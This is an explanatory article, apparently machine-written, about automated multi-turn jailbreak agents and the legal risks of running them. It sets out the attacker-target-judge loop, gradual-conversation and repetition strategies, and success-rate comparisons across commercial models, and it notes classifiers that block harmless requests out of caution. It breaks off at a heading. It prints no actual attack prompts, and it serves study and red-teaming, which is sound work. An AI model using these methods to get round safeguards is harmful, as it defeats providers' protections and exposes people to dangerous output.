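# Automated Multi-Turn Jailbreak Agents and the Contractual and Legal Risks of Running Them

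## Jailbreaks, chatbots and their safeguards

An automated jailbreak agent is a program that uses a language model to try to get a chatbot to give answers its developer meant to withhold. When the chatbot refuses, the agent writes another message that takes the refusal into account. It stops when it gets such an answer or its budget runs out. AI companies run these agents against their own products, and outsiders can run them too. The contractual and legal risks of a run depend largely on who starts it, which system it targets, and whose permission they have.

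A *jailbreak* is an input or a conversation that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. According to the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, the word first became familiar through Apple devices, whose owners altered the operating system to install software from outside Apple's store. Unlike those alterations, jailbreaking a chatbot normally leaves the model itself unchanged, so it still refuses the same requests from other customers.

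### The layers of a chatbot

A commercial chatbot is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developer first trains it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet and some of it violent, racist or sexist. A second phase of training shapes how the model answers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) says developers usually show the model examples of ideal answers, then reward it for outputs that people prefer. The model learns to refuse requests during this phase. The training makes harmful answers less likely but does not necessarily remove the knowledge behind them, and attackers can try to bring the suppressed capabilities back.

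Developers, and businesses building on their models, also set rules through a *system prompt*, a set of written instructions placed before every conversation. The system prompt has no special protection inside the model. The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that a chatbot processes both the maker's rules and the customer's message as text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data and only predicts the next token (a fragment of text).

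Since training and instructions can both fail, developers add other software around the model. A *safeguard classifier* is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks or flags harmful ones. Researchers often use the term "guardrail", which Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding large language models*, define more broadly as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on them. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of its Claude model, and several can run at once, each covering one type of harm. When a classifier detects a problem, the system can block the input or output, or add instructions to the system prompt so that the main model answers more cautiously.

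Developers choose how sensitive to make a classifier, and a more sensitive one wrongly blocks more harmless requests. In a July 2026 post on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless requests that the classifier blocks out of caution. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A block is therefore rather weak evidence that the user intended harm.

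Account enforcement deals with customers instead of single messages. Anthropic looks for patterns of violations and may respond with a warning or, in severe cases, close the account. The *Safeguards* collection in its help centre covers warnings and appeals, identity verification, and the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar stack for its Astra model, with trained refusals and system-level classifiers followed by offline detection and "threat disruption". Accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a stricter model that refuses a broader range of requests about cyberattacks, so the same prompt can get different answers depending on which account sends it.

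In discussions of jailbreaking, the *target model* means the chatbot under attack together with the filters around it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, distinguishes model-level from system-level mitigations in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). This distinction affects how refusal rates should be read. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company offers these figures as evidence about the training of the model itself, so they don't show that the remaining 8.5% would also get past the classifiers and account checks.

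### One bookshop, four kinds of trouble

Suppose a bookshop puts a chatbot on its website and configures it never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. Staff accounts are exempt because staff write the plot summaries. An ending could get out in at least four ways, which differ in what the person responsible controls.

In a jailbreak, a customer logs in under her own name and talks to the chatbot until it names the murderer. She types every word herself and wants the result. NIST classifies this as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's primary user and needs only *query access*, the ability to send messages and receive replies.

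*Prompt injection* requires a third party. For example, a rival author hides an instruction in a book description to reveal the ending of a competing novel, knowing that the chatbot consults descriptions when it makes recommendations. When a customer later asks for something to read, the chatbot reveals the ending. David C gives a workplace example in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the recruiter's AI system follows it and approves the candidate for interview. In both cases the attacker controls a resource that the model will process, and NIST notes that the person using the model is often the victim.

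Writers do not always use these terms consistently. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He also objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrongly classed jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition places jailbreaks under the wider heading of direct prompting attacks, which partly addresses his objection, but elsewhere it still describes an attacker who "could inject a jailbreak". Anyone reading a contract or a test report should check which sense its author intends, and in particular whether the hostile text came from the user or from somebody else.

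*Credential theft* gets past the login without tricking the chatbot. A stranger obtains a bookseller's password, logs in to the staff account and asks for the ending, and the chatbot supplies it, as configured. Companies treat this as a different problem from jailbreaking. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws, while such programmes do cover authentication flaws and access to other users' accounts. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot through a stolen or resold account commits both acts and is answerable for both.

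The last route bypasses the bookshop. Suppose its chatbot runs on an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the numerical parameters for anyone to download. A hobbyist downloads the same model, trains it further on his own computer until it stops refusing, and asks it whatever he likes. NIST calls the capability he uses *model control*, and notes that a company can give customers a version of it by letting them fine-tune a model it hosts. On the hobbyist's own machine, there is no outside classifier to get past and no account to close. The model's licence may still bind him, but the bookshop's terms of service don't, since he never used the service.

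### The parts of an automated attack

Automated jailbreak agents mostly concern the first of these cases, the customer in conversation. They usually have *black-box access*, meaning they see the service's replies but know little or nothing about the model's parameters or the filters around it. An attacker with *white-box access* has the weights and full knowledge of the system. Some services allow access between these two levels by returning extra information with each answer, such as the probabilities of its words.

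A *turn* is one message and its reply. A *session* is one continuous conversation, which may have many turns. Each of the chatbot's replies depends on the earlier turns in the session. An attack is *adaptive* if its next message depends on how the chatbot answered the earlier ones.

NIST describes an automated setup with three models. The *attacker model* writes and revises the messages, the target model answers them, and the *judge* decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. The setup needs only query access to each model, and no human has to step in between attempts. In the bookshop, the attacker model asks about the ending, the chatbot declines, and the judge marks the reply as a failure. The attacker model then tries again, taking the refusal into account. Judging is easy here because a reply either names the murderer or doesn't. It is much harder when the request is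 about something dangerous, because the judge has to decide whether a long and confident answer is correct and usable.

A judge can also be a person, and judges have legitimate uses. Anthropic tests Claude in extended multi-turn conversations before release and has its own models grade the replies, with human review as a check. Results are usually reported as an *attack success rate*, the share of either attempts or harmful requests that the judge counts as successful. These two shares can differ greatly for the same conversations.

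Some jailbreaks work on one request but fail on similar ones. Safety teams worry most about a *universal jailbreak*, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, because an attacker who has one doesn't need to start again for each question. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent. The operator, the software's author, the owner of the account the agent uses and whoever commissioned the test may be four different parties. In that case, only some of them will have agreed to the provider's *terms of service*, the contract between provider and user, which incorporates the usage policy.

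### Who runs them, and why

Developers are the least controversial operators of jailbreak agents. They call this red teaming, after military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. OpenAI says that intensive automated red teaming found universal jailbreaks, which it used to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards. For Astra, it says it retests old jailbreaks while its latest internal attackers look for new ones. Outsiders also do some of this work under agreement. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that Gleave leads, tests models for many frontier developers before release.

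Governments also test AI systems for jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it works with developers to improve their safeguards. The UK government (2025) says it published the findings, from two years of testing, to strengthen transparency and inform public debate. AISI also reports that finding a jailbreak takes increasing expert time for certain models, which suggests that skilled people still do a fair part of the work. Deutschlandfunk names DARPA, the US military research agency, among the state bodies interested in jailbreaking.

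The best account of academics, company staff and hobbyists comes from Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, they interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The group included professors, a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Their employers included Microsoft, Google, several universities and the AI-security firm Robust Intelligence. Most were motivated by curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm that chatbots might do. The study defines red teaming as non-malicious and manual, but that definition needs some care now, because the researchers recruited people who discussed their attacks openly online, which was unlikely to reach criminals, and because "manual" describes how people worked at the time. Security vendors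 have a more obvious motive, since they sell testing and protection to businesses that deploy chatbots.

Some hobbyists have become public figures. One who goes by Pliny the Liberator claims to have shown that Fable 5 is insecure and has published what he says is its system prompt. Deutschlandfunk reports that Anthropic denied it. Anthropic does not try to stop people from extracting system prompts, and publishes them itself. Whether extracting a prompt counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer meant to forbid.

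Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Their article mentions no automated agent in either case. The evidence that malicious people jailbreak chatbots is therefore good, but it is weaker for their use of autonomous multi-turn software, although nothing in the design of that software would stop them from using it.

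### The same program in different hands

If a security firm tests the bookshop's chatbot at the owner's request and a stranger runs the same program against it the next day, the two sets of messages could be identical. Anthropic faces a similar problem when people ask Claude for help with penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system to find its flaws. It says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that checks only the text of a conversation has no access to the signed agreement. Anthropic therefore expected Fable 5 to block such work until the company had better controls for limiting access to people it knows to be trustworthy. OpenAI likewise warns that its checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

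Computer-misuse offences depend on *authorisation*, which is permission to use a computer system in a given way. The firm in the example has authorisation from the bookshop, but perhaps not from the company that supplies the underlying model, whose terms may also apply. The stranger has authorisation from neither. What happens to the results also matters, since a tester reports a working jailbreak so that somebody can fix it, while a criminal uses or sells it.

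Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that independent researchers who probe for harmful outputs without permission violate developers' usage policies, even if they mean well. A *safe harbour* is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith testers from account bans, lawsuits or prosecution. It may not clearly cover these researchers, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security channels.

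## How an attack becomes automated, adaptive and multi-turn

Many recent jailbreak agents run without a person, react to refusals and hold long conversations. These are three separate properties, and a chatbot that resists attacks with one can still be vulnerable to attacks with another.

### Three separate properties

An attack is *automated* when software sends the messages without a person choosing each one. A script that works through a list of 2,000 prompts, each in a new session, is automated but not multi-turn. It is also not adaptive, because the chatbot's replies don't change the prompts it sends.

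An attack is *adaptive* when the attacker's next message depends on the last reply, and a person can do this without software. For example, a customer of the bookshop might ask its chatbot who the murderer is, read the refusal, and ask again in a new session with different wording. This attack is adaptive, but it isn't automated because she does it by hand, and it isn't multi-turn because each session has only one turn.

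*Multi-turn* means only that a session has more than one turn. Suppose another customer copies five questions from a web forum and pastes them one by one into a single conversation without reading the answers. The earlier exchanges affect the chatbot's fifth answer, but the customer would have asked the same fifth question whatever the chatbot wrote.

Real attacks mix these properties. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) collected 45 multi-turn methods in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of the field. One method relies on human attackers, some follow a fixed plan, and many use a language model to decide what to do at each turn. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing such methods, calls a conversation "offline" if the program writes all its messages beforehand and "online" if it writes each one after seeing the previous reply.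 Online attacks are adaptive by definition, but offline attacks are adaptive only if the program can change its messages after a refusal.

Li and colleagues use "multi-turn" a little more broadly than most people would, to include attacks that coordinate several sessions, however short each one is.

### The attack loop

Li and colleagues also describe a general procedure that covers all 45 methods. It uses the attacker model, target model and judge introduced earlier. The operator supplies a goal, a maximum number of turns and a score that counts as success. Each turn then goes as follows.

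1. The attacker model reads the history so far, decides how to proceed and writes a message.
2. The target model replies.
3. The program adds the message and the reply to the history.
4. The judge compares the result with the goal and gives it a score.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, the program stops and records a success. If no turns are left, it stops and records a failure. Otherwise it returns to the first step.

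Let q_t be the message at turn t and r_t the reply. Each turn adds the pair (q_t, r_t) to the history H_(t−1) to form H_t, and the judge gives the result a score s_t. The attack succeeds if s_t reaches the threshold τ within the limit of N turns.

In this loop, the target model receives only the messages in its own session, not the operator's goal, the judge's scores or the attacker model's reasoning. The attacker model usually has only black-box access, so it may be unable to tell whether the target model refused or a filter blocked the exchange.

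In many of these systems, the judge decides which attempts count as successes, and its scores also help the attacker model choose the next message. An error by the judge can therefore change the attack as well as the reported result. If the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the program stops early and reports a false success, while if it misses a real success, the program continues for unnecessary turns.

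A claim that one agent is "stronger" than another means little without the budget each was given. A ten-turn limit can allow thirty messages if a program runs three conversations in parallel, and more if it retries turns or starts over. Zhang and colleagues compared five existing attacks after fixing the number of turns, retries, interactions with the target and starting strategies, and found that some lost much of their advantage. Changing the judge also altered the results substantially. Their benchmark reports the share of 159 harmful requests that succeed, and they conclude that this share partly measures how much searching the experimenter allowed.

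This design developed quickly. In 2023 researchers had one language model revise a single prompt aimed at another, testing each version in a new conversation. Later programs carried on full conversations. In September 2024, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* still reported a lack of research into multi-turn attacks compared with single-turn ones. Li and colleagues finished their search for the 45 methods less than two years later, in August 2026.

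### One agent and several providers

Suppose an agent attacks chatbots from three companies. It runs the same loop separately for each target and keeps a separate history for each. Information kept on the attacker's side, which Li and colleagues call shared state, links the runs. What the agent learns from one company's refusal can affect what it sends to another company's chatbot, which has no record of that refusal.

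An agent with three targets succeeds if it jailbreaks any one of them, so its chance of success depends largely on the least resistant. If a single try has a 1% chance of success with one provider, 2% with another and 20% with the third, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80), or about 22%. That is only slightly more than the 20% chance with the least resistant chatbot alone. In practice the results probably aren't independent, since companies train their models to refuse many of the same things, and this would make the extra targets add even less.

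A report of the success rate for such a run should therefore name the provider that gave the answer. The statement "The agent succeeded on 22% of requests" would be accurate for the agent but would mislead readers about at least two of the three companies. Each provider also sees only its own part of the run, which limits what its monitoring can detect. The operator has a separate contract with each provider.

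There is less evidence on this arrangement than on single conversations. Of the 45 methods in the survey, 11 use several conversations or sessions, and these need not involve more than one company. Li and colleagues analyse these 11 methods but do not test them, because they found no implementations suitable for the controlled tests they wanted. All their experiments use one conversation at a time.

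### What repetition can do by itself

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so they can refuse a request once and answer the same request later. An agent that succeeds on its tenth turn may do so only because it had ten chances, rather than because the earlier conversation helped.

The arithmetic for one request is short. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

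1 − (1 − p)^n.

A chatbot that refuses a request 98% of the time (p = 2%) has a 64% chance of answering it at least once in fifty tries (n = 50).

Attempts are *independent* if the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. Attempts made in new sessions with an unchanged model are close to independent. Repeated requests within one conversation are not, because the model's earlier refusals stay in the context and influence its next reply. Attempts also stop being independent if the provider notices the pattern and closes the account.

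Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily researchers can overlook this arithmetic. They re-examined a paper that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from generating 392 answers to each request and picking the most promising, while the rival method got one answer per request. A request with only a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages measure different things and can't show which method is better.

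Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, then tested how well repetition works without any jailbreak method. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open-weight model from Meta, and collected fifty answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method reached 88%.

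This result is good evidence that an elaborate attack should be compared with plain repetition before anyone calls it effective, but it doesn't show that repetition would have an 83% success rate against a current chatbot. The experiment used settings that made the model's answers unusually variable, its judge was not identical to the one in the earlier evaluation, and some of the 160 "harmful" requests were close to harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers.

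### Why the formula fails for averages

The formula applies to a single request, but published success rates are almost always averages over a hundred or more. Putting an average into the formula gives the wrong answer whenever some requests are easier than others.

Consider a made-up test with 100 requests. The chatbot answers six of them every time, twelve of them half the time, and the other 82 never. On a single try, the expected number of successes is six plus half of twelve, or 12%. From that 12%, the formula gives 23% after two tries and 72% after ten. The real figures are 15% and 18%, and the rate never rises above 18% because the chatbot never answers the other 82 requests. The attempts in this example are independent, so the error comes entirely from treating all requests as equally likely to succeed.

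The correct average is 1 minus the mean of (1 − p_i)^n, where p_i is the chance that one attempt at request i succeeds and n is the number of attempts. Putting the average chance into the simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives an upper bound on what independent repetition can achieve across a set of requests. The two figures are equal only if all the requests have the same chance or there is one attempt.

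Real requests vary widely in how strongly models resist them. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied data from repeated jailbreak attempts on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, the results followed the formula, with the chance of continued failure falling exponentially. For most of the models, the average failure rate across all requests fell far more slowly, because a small number of very resistant requests were still failing long after the others had succeeded.

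The average improves more slowly when more requests have a near-zero chance of being answered on each try. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unanswered after n tries would be 1/(n + 1), or 9% after ten tries. If every request had the average chance of 50%, only about 0.1% would remain unanswered. The slower decline is a *power law*. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the number of requests with tiny chances also follows one near zero. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in their comparison, did not follow a power law because it answered every request within the number of attempts available, leaving no very hard requests to slow the average.

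Researchers still disagree about exactly how jailbreak success rises with the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) accepts that averaging over requests of unequal difficulty can produce power laws, but disputes that jailbreak success follows a clean one. It attributes a reported change of pattern at high numbers of attempts to the limited size of the test sets. The disagreement matters mainly when someone extrapolates from test results. A tester who makes a hundred attempts per request and predicts the result of a thousand is guessing about the most resistant requests, for which there is the least data.

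### Repetition against conversation

Li and colleagues compared repetition and conversation on the same 100 harmful requests. In the first condition, the attacker sent each request once, directly. In the second, it repeated the request after each refusal, with minor rewording, for up to ten turns. In the third, it approached the request gradually over a conversation of up to ten turns. The percentages below are the shares of requests for which any reply within the limit reached the judge's threshold. The final column applies the formula for ten independent tries to the first column of results, assuming every request had the same odds.

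| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual conversation | Ten independent tries (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

On GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, repetition raised the success rate from 12% to 18%, and the gradual conversation reached 71%. Li and colleagues take the results as a whole as a sign that how a conversation is organised contributes something beyond its length. That is a fair reading, at least for repetition within a single conversation.

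The small gain from repetition needs explaining, since two independent tries at 12% would already give 23% if all the requests were alike. The requests may differ widely in how likely they are to succeed, as in the made-up test above, which produces exactly 12% and 18% with independent attempts. Or a refusal may make the next refusal in the same conversation more likely. The published averages don't show which explanation is right, and both may be true.

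The smaller differences could also be due to chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. With 100 requests, a standard 95% interval around 12% runs from about 7% to 20%, and one around 18% runs from about 12% to 27%. The six-point difference on one model could easily be luck, although repetition did slightly better than the direct request on all four models. The gap between 18% and 71% is much too large to be due to chance.

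The experiment lacks the comparison that matters most to a sceptic, which is ten tries in ten new sessions. The last column of the table gives the ceiling for independent repetition. On GPT-4o it is 72%, almost the same as the gradual conversation's 71%. But repetition reaches that ceiling only if all 100 requests have nearly equal odds of success, and data from Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the odds vary widely between harmful requests. Ten new sessions would therefore probably have ended well below 71%. The same reasoning applies to Llama-3.3-70B, whose conversation result is already slightly above the ceiling, though that ceiling is rather uncertain because the direct rate was only five requests in 100.

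So the conversation probably added something on these models. How much is less clear, partly because GPT-4o scored every reply in the experiment, including its own. DeepSeek-V3 was also both the attacker and one of the targets.

A further experiment in the survey tested seven open-weight models, keeping the number of turns fixed and varying the content of the conversation. The attack with a deliberate order did better than both control conversations on four of the models. On the other three, one of the controls did just as well, so the benefit of a well-organised conversation varies by target.

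Li and colleagues also tried to measure the value of adaptation separately from the number of turns. They ran three versions of one agent, all with a limit of seven turns and the same number of retries. The version that followed a single fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests on GPT-4o and 27% on Gemini 3.1 Flash, while the most adaptive version succeeded on 82% and 47%. The versions' results differed by 20 points or more on every model, despite the shared turn limit. However, the adaptive version also had more plans to choose from, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from reacting to the target's replies.

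### How much of the conversation is necessary

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson study how much of the conversation a successful attack needed. They delete messages from the beginning, send the remaining ones unchanged in a new session, and let the target write new replies. If the judge gives the shortened conversation about the same score, the deleted messages were not necessary for the remaining ones to work. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of final messages that passes this test.

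They applied it to attacks by two existing programs with a limit of five turns. On average, about half of the messages were enough. More than half of the attacks that had succeeded in two turns worked again with the final message alone. To study the longest attacks, Wei and colleagues enlarged the sample to 1,500 harmful requests, 111 of which led to a successful five-turn attack by one of the programs. These attacks needed 51% of their messages on average, or between two and three out of five.

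These results count against the idea that every turn of a multi-turn attack helps to gradually weaken the target's resistance. They don't show that a single message would usually be enough. An attack with two or three messages is still multi-turn, and Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may have needed the deleted turns to find the later ones. For example, an agent may need three turns to learn how a chatbot reacts before it can write the two that succeed, even if those two would also work on their own.

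The "about half" figure is also approximate. The target generates a new answer in every replay, so a short version may sometimes pass by luck, and searching for the shortest passing version tends to select these cases. Conversations that no replay could reproduce have no effective horizon.

Much of the disagreement about turns arises because finding a successful message is different from delivering it. The extra turns matter when assessing whether a chatbot will resist a determined agent, because they are part of the agent's search. Once a successful transcript circulates online, the relevant number is how many of its messages a stranger would have to copy.

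A result from Zhang and colleagues also favours the sceptics. They compared agents that deliberately invent varied approaches with agents that sample repeatedly, and partly at random, from one fixed approach. Under the right conditions, repeated sampling could rival deliberate variety. Some of a multi-turn agent's apparent ingenuity may therefore be repetition, with whole conversations repeated instead of single prompts. This support for Wei and colleagues isn't wholly independent, because Wei and Erichson worked on both papers.

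### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

Most of the models in these experiments are old, small or open-weight. The broadest figures for commercial models come from Cisco, which sells AI-security products and so has an interest in finding that models need more protection. Its paper *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports single-turn and multi-turn success rates for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15.

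The percentages here are shares of attempts. The single-turn figures for the Nova models are arithmetic from the changes that Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
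| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Eight of the 15 models differed by more than 15 points between the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Five rose from single-turn to multi-turn, and three, all Amazon's, fell. Nova 2 Lite ranks far behind GPT-5.4 on single-turn results but first of all 15 on multi-turn results. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* warned in 2024 that protection against single-turn attacks doesn't guarantee protection against multi-turn ones, or the reverse, and Cisco's figures support this for much newer models.

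The two Grok rows show the same model with reasoning switched off and on. The multi-turn success rate was about half as high with reasoning on, so a rate quoted for "Grok 4.1 Fast" without the configuration could be off by 45 points.

Conley and Chang's "paired" evaluation matches results by model. The single prompts and multi-turn attacks come from separate test sets, so the table doesn't show whether the same requests do better or worse in conversation. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts and tested the models without system prompts or content filters, so the chatbots that customers use may resist more attacks. The multi-turn attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, with nearly five attacks in each, but the study calculates its margins of error as if each attack were a separate trial. Attacks within one conversation probably resemble each other. If so, the true margins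 are wider.

The study can't show whether the turns themselves matter, because a multi-turn attacker also gets more tries. The formula gives about 24% for ten independent tries at GPT-5.4's single-turn rate of 2.74%, very close to the multi-turn rate of 24.68%. The 24% is an upper limit, for the reason given earlier, and the comparison is rough because the test sets differ. Repetition could still explain a good part of the increase. It can't explain why Amazon's Nova models had lower multi-turn rates, since extra tries never reduce the chance of at least one success. Either the multi-turn requests were harder for the Nova models, or something about a conversation made these models more careful.

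A cleaner test would use the same requests and judge throughout, and give the attacker the same number of replies from the target in two conditions. The attacker would get those replies across separate new sessions in one condition and within a single conversation in the other. Neither Cisco nor Li and colleagues ran this test. Until someone runs it on current models, a higher success rate for multi-turn attacks is sound evidence that a model is vulnerable to a persistent agent, but weaker evidence that the conversation itself causes the vulnerability.

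## What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate depends on what researchers count as a success and what total they divide by. Changing either can change the rate tenfold, even if the chatbot's behavior stays the same.

### What to divide by

The word "attempt" is a common source of confusion. Some researchers use it for one message and its reply, some for a whole conversation, and some for an automated search that sends many messages in pursuit of one goal. At least four rates are in use:

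- *Per attempt*, in the narrow sense of one message and its reply: the share of replies that the judge counts as harmful.
- *Per conversation*: the share of conversations that contain at least one such reply.
- *Per request*: the share of harmful requests that a particular chatbot answered at least once, in any conversation.
- *Per set of models*: the share of harmful requests that at least one chatbot in the set answered at least once.

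For each attacker a, target m, request i and turn t, let y be 1 if the judge counts the reply as harmful and 0 if not. The rate per attempt is the average of y. The rate per conversation takes the maximum of y over the turns of each conversation, then averages over conversations. The rate per request for one target takes the maximum over turns and attackers. The rate for a set of models takes the maximum over turns, attackers and targets, then averages over requests. A maximum is never smaller than an average, so if all conversations have the same length, each rate is at least as high as the one before it.

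A success rate can also set the threshold for a different measure. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* rates each model by what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

### One experiment, many percentages

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), published in the February issue of *Nature Communications*, produced a quotable figure of 97.14%. The study used nine target models and four attackers, which were *reasoning models* that work through a problem in steps before they answer. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each target for each of 70 harmful requests in seven areas, including cybercrime, poison and weapons. The 36 pairings of attacker and target produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

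Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. The researchers reserved 5 for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, and counted only a 5 as a success. That standard is demanding for a single reply but was much easier for a request to meet, because a request counted as a success if any reply in any of the 36 pairings scored 5. Each request had 360 chances, and 68 of the 70 requests succeeded.

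The same experiment also gives these figures. The counts out of 70 are arithmetic from the published percentages.

| What the rate covers | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, any attacker and any target | 68 of 70 | 97.14% |
| Requests, DeepSeek-V3 as target, any attacker | 63 of 70 | 90% |
| Requests, GPT-4o as target, any attacker | 43 of 70 | 61.43% |
| Requests, o4-mini as target, any attacker | 24 of 70 | 34.29% |
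| Requests, Claude 4 Sonnet as target, any attacker | 2 of 70 | 2.86% |
| Requests, Qwen3 235B as attacker, any target | 9 of 70 | 12.86% |
| Replies to cybercrime requests, all pairings | | 7.89% |
| Replies to drug requests, all pairings | | 2.31% |

DeepSeek-V3 alone accounts for 63 of the 68 successful requests, so the other eight targets together added five. The 97% figure is 34 times the success rate against Claude 4 Sonnet, so it does not give the chance of jailbreaking any particular chatbot.

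Cybercrime had the highest rate per reply of the seven areas and drugs the lowest. These low rates are also an imperfect measure of success. If a chatbot gives full instructions in the sixth of ten turns and nothing harmful in the other nine, the rate per reply is 10%, even though the attacker got everything it asked for. The rate also depends on what the attacker does after it succeeds. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped asking once they had an answer, which lowered the share of harmful replies they received, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more.

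The article gives no overall success rate per conversation, but its other figures limit what the rate could be for seven of the nine targets. For these seven, it reports how many requests reached the top score, for a total of 255 out of 490 combinations of request and target. Each combination covers four conversations, one per attacker, and at least one conversation must have succeeded in each of the 255. The success rate was therefore at least 255 out of 1,960 conversations, or 13%. Because the attacker Qwen3 235B reached the top score on only nine requests, the rate was at most about 42%, far below 97%.

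### What the controls rule out

In one of two control experiments, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the 70 requests directly to each target. The average harm score was below 0.5, and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring answers, with 3 out of 70. So the targets would not have answered most of these requests without the attack. As in Cisco's tests, extra tries could still explain part of the difference, since each target gave forty replies per request in the main experiment but only one in the control.

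In the other control, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, was the attacker and had the same instructions. Only 4 of the 900 replies it drew (0.4%) reached the top score, well below even the 2.31% for drug requests in the main experiment. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to a high success rate. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which comes from one non-reasoning model and a random subset of the requests. Reasoning was clearly not sufficient, because Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model and mostly failed. Its messages often disclosed the aim of the attack, and it sometimes confused its role and began defending the target.

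The researchers acknowledge that they checked some answers by hand but could not confirm that the rest were accurate, and that whether instructions are "executable" is highly subjective. They also note that they stopped at ten turns, and they think better instructions for the attacker would have raised the success rate. The models' overlapping roles are another reason for caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as attacker, target and judge, and Grok 3 generated the requests and served as a target and judge. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots people use in October 2026. The finding that off-the-shelf models could run such conversations unsupervised should still hold.

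The judges' agreement was good by one measure and moderate by another. Their intraclass correlation, which is high when scores rise and fall together, averaged 0.883 out of 1. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on the category chosen, averaged 0.516. The three researchers also scored 100 random replies, and their scores closely matched the judges' averages, with a correlation of 0.925. But fewer than 8% of replies in any area received the top score, so a random hundred would contain only a few of them. The check is therefore good evidence that the judges could tell refusals from help, but weaker evidence that they could tell a 4 from a 5, the distinction on which every success rate in the study depends.

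### How judges go wrong

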